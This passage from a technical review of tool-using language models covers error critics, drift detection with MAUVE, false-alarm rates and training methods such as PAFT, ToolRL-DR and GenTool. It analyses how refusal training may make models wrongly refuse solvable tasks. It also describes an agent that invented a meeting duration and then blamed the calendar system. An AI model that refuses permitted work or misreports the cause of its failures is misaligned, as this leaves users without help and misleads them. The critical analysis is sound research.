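The critic makes the executed calls safer in both tests, but on ToolAlpaca the agent completes about 2% of tasks whatever the response. Only 27% of the failed runs contain an error of the kind the critic is designed to detect, so even perfect repair of all those runs could not raise success above about 28%. Most failures come from malformed calls, invented tool names, arguments of the wrong type or a refusal to make a necessary call.

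False blocks accumulate over a long task, as other errors do. If the critic has an independent 13.2% chance of blocking each correct call, five correct calls will all pass on the first attempt only about 49% of the time.

A detector could instead predict whether a run will fail for any reason. *Dream2Discern* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains an auditor to predict failure from the beginning of a run by several cooperating agents, and reports over 90% weighted accuracy on two benchmarks. Early warnings could be useful because many failures are avoidable. When the researchers edited one step in recorded runs and resumed them, 85.7% of the verified continuations of failed runs succeeded. But a failure score doesn't identify which step to change, and an auditor trained on recorded runs may be less accurate on unfamiliar ones.

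### Drift in the whole stream

An operator can compare recent inputs with training inputs as groups, rather than judging each input individually. Seegmiller and Preum (2026) did this in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, using the LENS framework and WildChat, a collection of a million real user prompts from 2023 and 2024. They split the English prompts by time, user type and region to create 192 combinations of training and test data.

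LENS compares two samples of 1,000 prompts each in four ways. MAUVE turns the prompts into vectors, groups similar vectors and compares how the two samples are spread over the groups. Its score is close to 1 for similar samples and close to 0 for very different ones. The Δ-score estimates how representative one sample is of the other, and BLEU measures the sequences of words they share. Perplexity measures how well a model trained on the first sample predicts the second. MAUVE was the best at distinguishing real shifts from random variation. Perplexity could barely distinguish them, possibly because the models had already been pretrained on so much varied text.

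To relate drift to performance, Seegmiller and Preum trained one model on the old prompts and another, the "oracle", on prompts from the same group as the test prompts. GPT-4o then compared the two models' replies. The table shows the results averaged over three base models.

| Comparison | MAUVE | Old-data model loses | Old-data model wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random samples | 0.96 | not tested | not tested |
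| Different times | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| Different user groups | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Different regions | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

The average loss rate of 73% is the share of comparisons lost, not a 73% fall in quality. As the time between training and test grew, drift and losses both increased. But MAUVE doesn't predict losses across different kinds of shift. User groups differ less than time periods by this measure, yet the loss rate across user groups is twice as high.

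The experimental design may explain part of this. In the tests over time, both models could learn from the same early months, whereas models for different user groups had no users in common. Frequent users also tend to reuse templates, so the oracle may have trained on prompts almost identical to the test prompts.

An operator of a retriever or tool-using model could use the same approach on its logs, with random samples from the training period as a baseline. MAUVE would show that the inputs had changed, but the operator would still need some recent requests with correct answers to measure how much accuracy had fallen.

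### False alarms when shifts are rare

A detector with good scores can still be wrong in most of its alarms. Suppose 2% of queries are shifted, and a detector catches 95% of them but also flags 10% of familiar queries. Of 10,000 queries, 200 are shifted and 9,800 are familiar. The detector raises 190 correct alarms and 980 false ones, so the share of correct alarms is

$$\frac{0.02\times0.95}{0.02\times0.95+0.98\times0.10} = \frac{190}{1170} \approx 16\%.$$

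This share would rise to 66% if the false alarm rate were 1% instead of 10%. If the rate stayed at 10% but 30% of all queries were shifted, the share would be about 80%. AUROC doesn't reflect this problem because it doesn't depend on how common shifted queries are.

The total number of alarms can reveal drift even when most individual alarms are false. If the share of shifted queries doubled to 4%, the expected number of alarms would rise from 1,170 to 1,340. If queries were independent, the total would typically vary by only about 32 alarms by chance, so the increase would stand out.

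### Responding to an alarm

The right response depends on how often alarms are correct and how much a false one costs. Falling back on BM25 can do more harm than good. In the FEVER results from Liu and colleagues, switching from CorpusBrain to BM25 would gain 5.8 points on misspelled queries and lose 31.3 on correctly spelled ones. If $g$ is the gain from a correct alarm and $l$ the loss from a false one, switching pays only if the share of correct alarms exceeds

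$$\frac{l}{g+l} = \frac{31.3}{5.8+31.3} \approx 84\%.$$

At 16%, the flagged queries would score about 25 points lower on average. (This assumes that false alarms fall on queries of ordinary difficulty. If they fall on harder ones, the loss is smaller.)

Dense retrieval can be a better fallback when documents are new. In the replication on growing collections, the dense retriever DPR-HN scored 22.9 points higher than the generative model NCI on new Natural Questions documents and only 4.5 points lower on the original ones. Switching flagged queries to DPR-HN would therefore raise their average score if more than about 16% of them concerned new documents. But the detector would have to recognise queries about new documents, which may look just like the training queries.

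Merging the results of both systems avoids a complete switch but requires a second search. Comparing the query with the documents the model has returned takes less computation. *DOGR* (2025) ranks documents by multiplying each docid's probability by the similarity between the query's vector and the document's. A very low similarity could also trigger a fallback, even if the docid is valid.

A model can also use similarity to decide when to abstain. *MedFabric* (2026) tests a detector of false medical statements, giving it the right evidence in half the cases and the wrong evidence in the other half. The detector was then restricted to cases where the question and the evidence shared enough distinctive words, and the rest would go to human reviewers. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 61.0 to 74.2 on the cases it answered. The wrong passages were easy to recognise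 because their average similarity was 0.03, against 0.37 for the right ones. The wrong passages that a retriever returns are often about a closely related subject and would be harder to filter out.

A system can also respond to an alarm by doing extra work instead of refusing to answer. In *Beyond Self-Knowledge* (2026), a language model's stated confidence determines which questions get additional retrieval. This worked better than giving the same amount of retrieval to random questions, even though the stated confidence was a poor estimate of actual accuracy. The score only has to rank questions roughly by need for this purpose, whereas a system that promises to answer only when the risk of error is below 5% needs accurate probabilities. But the gains may be small. *The Magnitude Mirage* cites a 2025 evaluation by Chifu and colleagues in which choosing how to process each query based on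 its predicted performance brought only marginal improvements.

When a tool call lacks information, the best response is usually to ask the user. The Latent Critic's specific messages helped agents do this. After a block, agents recovered in 37.0% of cases on tasks from the same source and 29.3% on ToolAlpaca, compared with 23.9% and 20.0% after a general message. Many agents still guessed again or gave up. In one run, the critic blocked a meeting with an invented date, time and duration. The agent asked for the day and time but invented the duration again, and after the second block it attributed the failure to the calendar system. Models trained only on solvable tasks rarely refuse or ask on their own, so the surrounding software may have to ask the user instead.

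## Training tool-using models for unfamiliar tools and tasks

Detectors and fallbacks leave the model unchanged, but developers can also change its training so that fewer tools, errors and tasks are unfamiliar to it later. They can alter the examples the model imitates, disturb its tools during RL, or write new tools that force it to compare descriptions. All of these methods have raised scores on changed tasks, but some of the tests contain the same kinds of change as the training. High scores on those tests don't show that a model can handle other changes.

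### The same steps in a new subject

OpenAgent's domain-transfer test measures how well ordinary training carries over to a new subject. Lv and colleagues moved their tasks from places in Beijing to medical registration and replaced each of the twelve tools with a medical counterpart, but kept the order of the lookups the same. For example, the tool for adult ticket prices became one for check-up prices, and the distance tool became one for measuring ambulance routes.

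| | Untuned model | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks solved | 29.3% | 82.3% | 91.4% |
| Medical tasks solved | 26.8% | 59.2% | 87.8% |
| Relative loss | 9% | 28% | 4% |
| Invalid calls on medical tasks | 22.5% | 16.1% | 7.5% |

The SFT model lost 23 points and the RL model lost less than 4. Both models kept more of their scores with longer training. The share kept rose from 60% after 200 steps to 72% after 800 for the SFT model, and from 77% after 80 steps to 96% after 280 for the RL model.

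The shift is probably smaller than the name "domain transfer" suggests. In one published example, the medical task asks about the same random string as an original task, and the tool returns the same coordinates. The test therefore seems to change mainly the wording of the requests and tools. The RL model solved 87.8% of the medical tasks, but only 43.6% when the subject stayed the same and the loop of lookups ran backwards. The medical result shows that the model can follow a familiar plan with unfamiliar tool names, which is easier than working out a new plan.

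### Altered examples in supervised fine-tuning

In ordinary SFT on OpenAgent, every example comes from a successful run with the same tools. Lv and colleagues propose Perturbation-Augmented Fine-Tuning (PAFT), which replaces some of these examples with altered copies:

$$\mathcal{D}_{\text{PAFT}} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{D}_{\text{clean}} \,\cup\, \alpha\cdot\mathcal{G}(\mathcal{D}_{\text{clean}}).$$

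Here $\mathcal{D}_{\text{clean}}$ is the original set, $\mathcal{G}$ is the procedure that alters examples, and $\alpha$ is the share of altered examples, normally 0.3. If the total stayed at 6,050 examples, 4,235 would be clean and 1,815 altered. Training is otherwise the same as ordinary SFT.

The procedure makes three kinds of change:

- *Feedback.* It inserts an unexpected result after a call, followed by a corrected call and the original result. For example, the distance tool might first reply that it now needs a different mode. The model learns to write the corrected call.
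- *Solvability.* It replaces a normal result with a fatal error when no other tool can do the job, and replaces the rest of the run with a refusal.
- *Names and descriptions.* Another language model rewrites the tools' names and documentation with synonyms and small additions.

The table shows results after 800 training steps. The first three columns of figures give the relative change in accuracy from unchanged tasks, in percent. The last gives the percentage of unsolvable tasks that the model refused.

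| Training | Familiar name, new documentation | Redirection to another tool | Test labelled "reversed lookups" | Refusals after a fatal error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | −50.4 | −45.3 | −28.0 | 0.2 |
| PAFT with 30% altered | −4.1 | −5.3 | −9.8 | 99.6 |
| Feedback changes only | −30.1 | −3.2 | −27.0 | 1.7 |
| Solvability changes only | −38.9 | −36.5 | −31.7 | 99.2 |
| Name changes only | −14.9 | −34.2 | −10.6 | 2.1 |
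| PAFT with 20% altered | −6.9 | −7.7 | −15.8 | 90.4 |
| PAFT with 40% altered | −5.3 | −7.8 | −11.1 | 96.4 |

The loss of 50.4 is a percentage of the starting score, not a number of points. Lv and colleagues do not report how many unchanged tasks the PAFT model solves, so its loss in points is unknown.

After 200 training steps, PAFT's change on the first test is +28.6%. A misleading tool name can't make tasks easier, so the changes are probably relative to the ordinary SFT model's score at the same stage, which was only 65.6% after 200 steps. If so, PAFT solves about 84% of the tasks with misleading names after 200 steps and 79% after 800. Both figures are well above the RL model's 64.3% on the same test.

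The third test is probably the domain-transfer test, although Lv and colleagues label it as the reversed loop of lookups. The figures don't match their detailed results for reversed lookups, but they match the domain-transfer results to the first decimal place for the untuned model and all four stages of SFT. If this is the domain-transfer test, PAFT solved about 74% of the medical tasks, more than ordinary SFT (59.2%) but fewer than RL (87.8%), and its effect on reversed lookups, the hardest change for both original models, is unknown.

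The redirection column is also doubtful, because it lists a 45.3% loss for the SFT model, while the detailed results show a loss of 21% to 41% on that test, depending on the tool. The improvement is large on any of these figures, but its exact size is uncertain.

In the partial versions, the model learns to refuse only from the solvability examples. Name changes account for almost all the improvement on the third test, which makes sense if that test mainly renames the tools. On the first test, each kind of change helps by itself, but combining them helps far more, perhaps because the model must both read the new description and stop following a memorised sequence.

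The evidence for altering exactly 30% of the examples is weak. Altering 20% clearly reduces refusals, but accuracy on the first test's 880 tasks differs by about one point between 30% and 40%, which could be chance.

The tests also differ in how new they were to the model. Lv and colleagues write that they generated the altered training examples without knowledge of the test variations. But the feedback examples, as they describe them, include redirection to another tool, and the solvability examples contain fatal errors, so the model trained on the same kinds of event that these two tests contain. Pairing a familiar tool name with new documentation is a better test of generalisation, because the training examples, as described, reworded tools but did not give an old name a new function.

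### Refusals of solvable tasks

A model that refused everything would score 100% on unsolvable tasks, so PAFT's score of 99.6% is hard to interpret without its refusal rate on solvable ones, which Lv and colleagues do not report. If 5% of requests were unsolvable, and a model refused 99.6% of those and 10% of the rest, then out of 1,000 requests it would correctly refuse about 50 and wrongly refuse 95.

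The redirection results show that PAFT does not give up after every error, because a model that did would fail those tasks and PAFT loses only about 5%. However, a redirection message names the tool to use instead. Recovery is harder when the error message mentions no alternative but the list contains a spare tool. In OpenAgent, that message is "This tool is unavailable now" and the fatal error is "The tool is not available", so the model can tell the two situations apart only by checking the other tools. PAFT's published results include the fatal error but not the case with a spare tool, where a model trained to refuse would be most likely to give up too soon.

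They also leave out requests with missing information, which OpenAgent includes and which the original models handled badly. All of PAFT's refusal examples contain a fatal error message, so a model could learn to stop when it reads one without learning to notice, for example, that a user asking for the distance between two places has named only one.

### Disturbed tools in reinforcement learning

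Domain randomisation comes from robotics. Developers train a robot's controller in a simulator and vary conditions such as friction, mass and sensor noise, so that real-world conditions are less likely to fall outside the range seen in training. Zhou and colleagues applied the idea to tool use in a method called ToolRL-DR.

DR-Full and DR-Mixed are two versions of ToolRL, a published RL recipe that trains Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO and rewards correct tool names and arguments. Both keep ToolRL's code and settings and change only the 4,000 training examples. DR-Full trains entirely on disturbed examples, while DR-Mixed keeps about half of the clean ones. The disturbances are the 16 types from the accompanying benchmark, AgentRobustBench (RobustBench-TC in an earlier version), that developers can write into an example in advance, such as typos, duplicate tool names and misleading descriptions. Training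 leaves out the benchmark's six runtime errors, such as timeouts. One run took about 9.3 hours on two workstation GPUs.

The table gives the percentage of tasks each 3B model solved.

| Model | Clean | Observation | Action | Reward | Transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tool-use RL | 60.8 | 59.4 | 41.3 | 16.2 | 37.1 |
| ToolRL, clean examples | 63.8 | 61.8 | 49.5 | 18.8 | 32.3 |
| DR-Mixed | 65.8 | 60.9 | 50.6 | 29.5 | 42.6 |
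| DR-Full | 64.3 | 63.4 | 49.6 | 31.2 | 41.2 |

On runtime errors, the gap between clean and transition accuracy shrank by about 27%, from 31.5 points for ToolRL to 23.1 for DR-Full. Zhou and colleagues had expected no improvement, and they suggest that the disturbed examples made the model more persistent. Consistent with this, ToolRL made no further call after a runtime error in 380 of 1,194 cases, compared with about 240 for DR-Full. DR-Full made slightly more wrong calls, about 462 compared with 428, but solved 106 more cases.

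The choice of baseline makes the result look stronger than it is. Before any tool-use RL, the model already had a gap of only 23.7 points. RL on clean examples widened the gap, while with RL on disturbed examples it was about the same as before. DR-Full solves 4.1 points more of the transition cases than the original model, but also 3.5 points more of the clean tasks. The method seems mostly to prevent damage that RL on clean examples would have caused, which is still useful to a developer who wants the benefits of RL.

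The test tasks come from different datasets than the training tasks, so no examples repeat. For the observation, action and reward columns, however, the types of disturbance are the same in training and testing. To test the effect of an unfamiliar type, Zhou and colleagues trained one model on only observation and action disturbances, and another on all three types with the same number of examples. On tasks with reward disturbances, the first model solved 23.0% and the second 30.3%, compared with 18.8% for ToolRL. Training on the other two types therefore provided a little over a third of the improvement, and the rest required training on reward disturbances themselves. Even that third may overstate how general the benefit is, since action and reward disturbances both add a competing tool to the list.

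Training on a disturbance doesn't always make a model better at handling it, either. Both new versions were trained on many examples of duplicate tool names, but they score about the same as ToolRL in the action column. Zhou and colleagues think model size may be the limiting factor. Another possibility is that some of these tasks are ambiguous. If two tools share a name and only one has a description, the model may not be able to learn from more examples which tool the software will run.

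Real services can also fail more than once, but in the standard transition test the error appears only after the first call. When Zhou and colleagues let a timeout recur up to three times, ToolRL's recovery rate fell from 47.7% to 14.6%. They did not report this test for DR-Full, so it is unclear whether its greater persistence lasts beyond one retry. As a next step, they propose including runtime errors in RL and rewarding successful retries.

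### Pairs of tools that differ in one respect

Training on reworded tools teaches a model that names can change, but not how to choose between two tools that could both answer a request. *GenTool* (He, Neville and colleagues, 2025) trains models on pairs of examples in which the same request needs a different tool because the list of tools has changed.

Suppose a user asks for the best restaurants in New York and the cuisines they serve. In the first kind of pair, called zero-to-one, one example has no suitable tool, so the model should reply directly. The other adds a search tool, which the model should call. In the second kind, called weak-to-strong, one example has only a tool that lists restaurants without their cuisines, and the model should use it because nothing better is available. The other adds a tool that returns both, and the model should use that instead. A model that memorises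 which tool goes with which request will get one example in every pair wrong.

He et al. started with 800 requests from UltraTool, an existing dataset, each of which needs a single tool. GPT-4o wrote weaker versions of the tools, about ten new requests for each new tool, and the correct calls. This produced 834 new tools, 8,515 requests and 33,286 training examples. Each example gives the model about five similar tools and the option of replying directly. The model first ranks all of these options, then writes a call to the highest-ranked one. Leaving out the ranking step lowered performance by up to 10.9%.

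The table gives the percentage of test cases in which each model chose the right tool. "Half of each pair" means that He and colleagues kept only one of the two contrasting examples.

| Model | No fine-tuning | Original 800 requests | Half of each pair | GenTool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 29.0 | 31.6 | 61.5 | 86.3 |
| Phi-3.5-3B | 24.2 | 55.5 | 80.8 | 87.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 45.3 | 18.3 | 51.0 | 80.3 |
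| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.5 | 48.1 | 60.5 | 90.2 |

Fine-tuning on the original requests barely helped the smallest model and made Mistral-7B much worse, bringing it close to the 17% expected from random choice among six options. This is probably because each original request has one right tool, so the examples never show when to reply directly or when to prefer a better tool. ToolLLaMA, an earlier model trained on thousands of web services, scored only 17.7%. He et al. attribute the low score to differences between its training data and UltraTool.

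GenTool's gains are large, but the comparison can't separate the benefit of contrasting examples from the benefit of more data. The full version has twice as many examples as the version with half of each pair, and about 40 times as many as the original set. ZeroGR's experiments with a growing number of retrieval tasks had the same problem. He and colleagues report that more data alone has limits, and that performance dropped by 67% when they trained only on cases similar to the test set. This suggests that the variety of the examples matters as well as their number.

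The test has four parts, which differ in whether the request and the right tool appeared in training. The most informative part pairs a familiar request with an unfamiliar tool. The model may have learned to answer that request directly because no suitable tool was available, but it now has to call the new tool instead of repeating the memorised answer.

But an unfamiliar tool in this test is not necessarily out of distribution. GPT-4o produced all the cases by the same procedure before He and colleagues divided them into training and test sets, so the tools share a format, a style and a source of requests. In the weak-to-strong examples, the better tool is always the original and the weaker one is always GPT-4o's version, so a model could learn to recognise GPT-4o's writing style instead of comparing what the tools do. A test with weak and strong tools from another source would show whether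 this happens.

The benchmarks used in DIVE, such as MedAgentBench, are a stricter test than GenTool's because other groups built them. GenTool's test changes individual requests and tools but keeps the rest of the setting the same. Each request also needs only one tool call, so the results don't show whether the model could combine unfamiliar tools into a plan.

### From small models to strong ones

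These experiments trained models with one to eight billion parameters. GenTool's benefit does not clearly decline with model size within that range. The full method scores 25 points higher than training on half of each pair for the 1B Llama model and 30 points higher for the 8B one, but only 7 points higher for Phi-3.5-3B.

All four GenTool models choose the right tool more often than GPT-4o, which scored 75.9% without fine-tuning. This doesn't mean a one-billion-parameter model is better at using tools in general, because the small models had thousands of examples of how this dataset defines a suitable tool, while GPT-4o had only the prompt. The advantage also shrinks when the model has to fill in the arguments. The 1B model gave the right values 68.8% of the time, about the same as GPT-4o mini's 69.1%.

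ToolRL-DR training has been tested at only one model size, 3B. DR-Full solves 31.2% of the tasks with misleading names or descriptions, more than LoopTool-32B (27.0%) but less than o4-mini (38.2%) or Qwen3-32B (38.8%). After runtime errors, it scores 41.2%, above LoopTool-32B (38.3%) and Qwen3-32B (37.7%) but below o4-mini (43.2%). A small model can therefore match much larger ones on disturbed tasks, even though it solves fewer clean ones. The larger models also have room to improve, but Zhou and colleagues leave open whether the same training would help them.

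A strong model may gain less because its earlier training may already have covered many of these changes. GPT-5-mini, for instance, already handled renamed actions in ALFWorld, though not in WebShop. Narrow fine-tuning could also make such a model worse at some things it already does well, as happened when Mistral-7B was trained on the original UltraTool requests. A developer can check for both effects by testing the model before and after training, on unchanged tasks and on a kind of change absent from the new examples.
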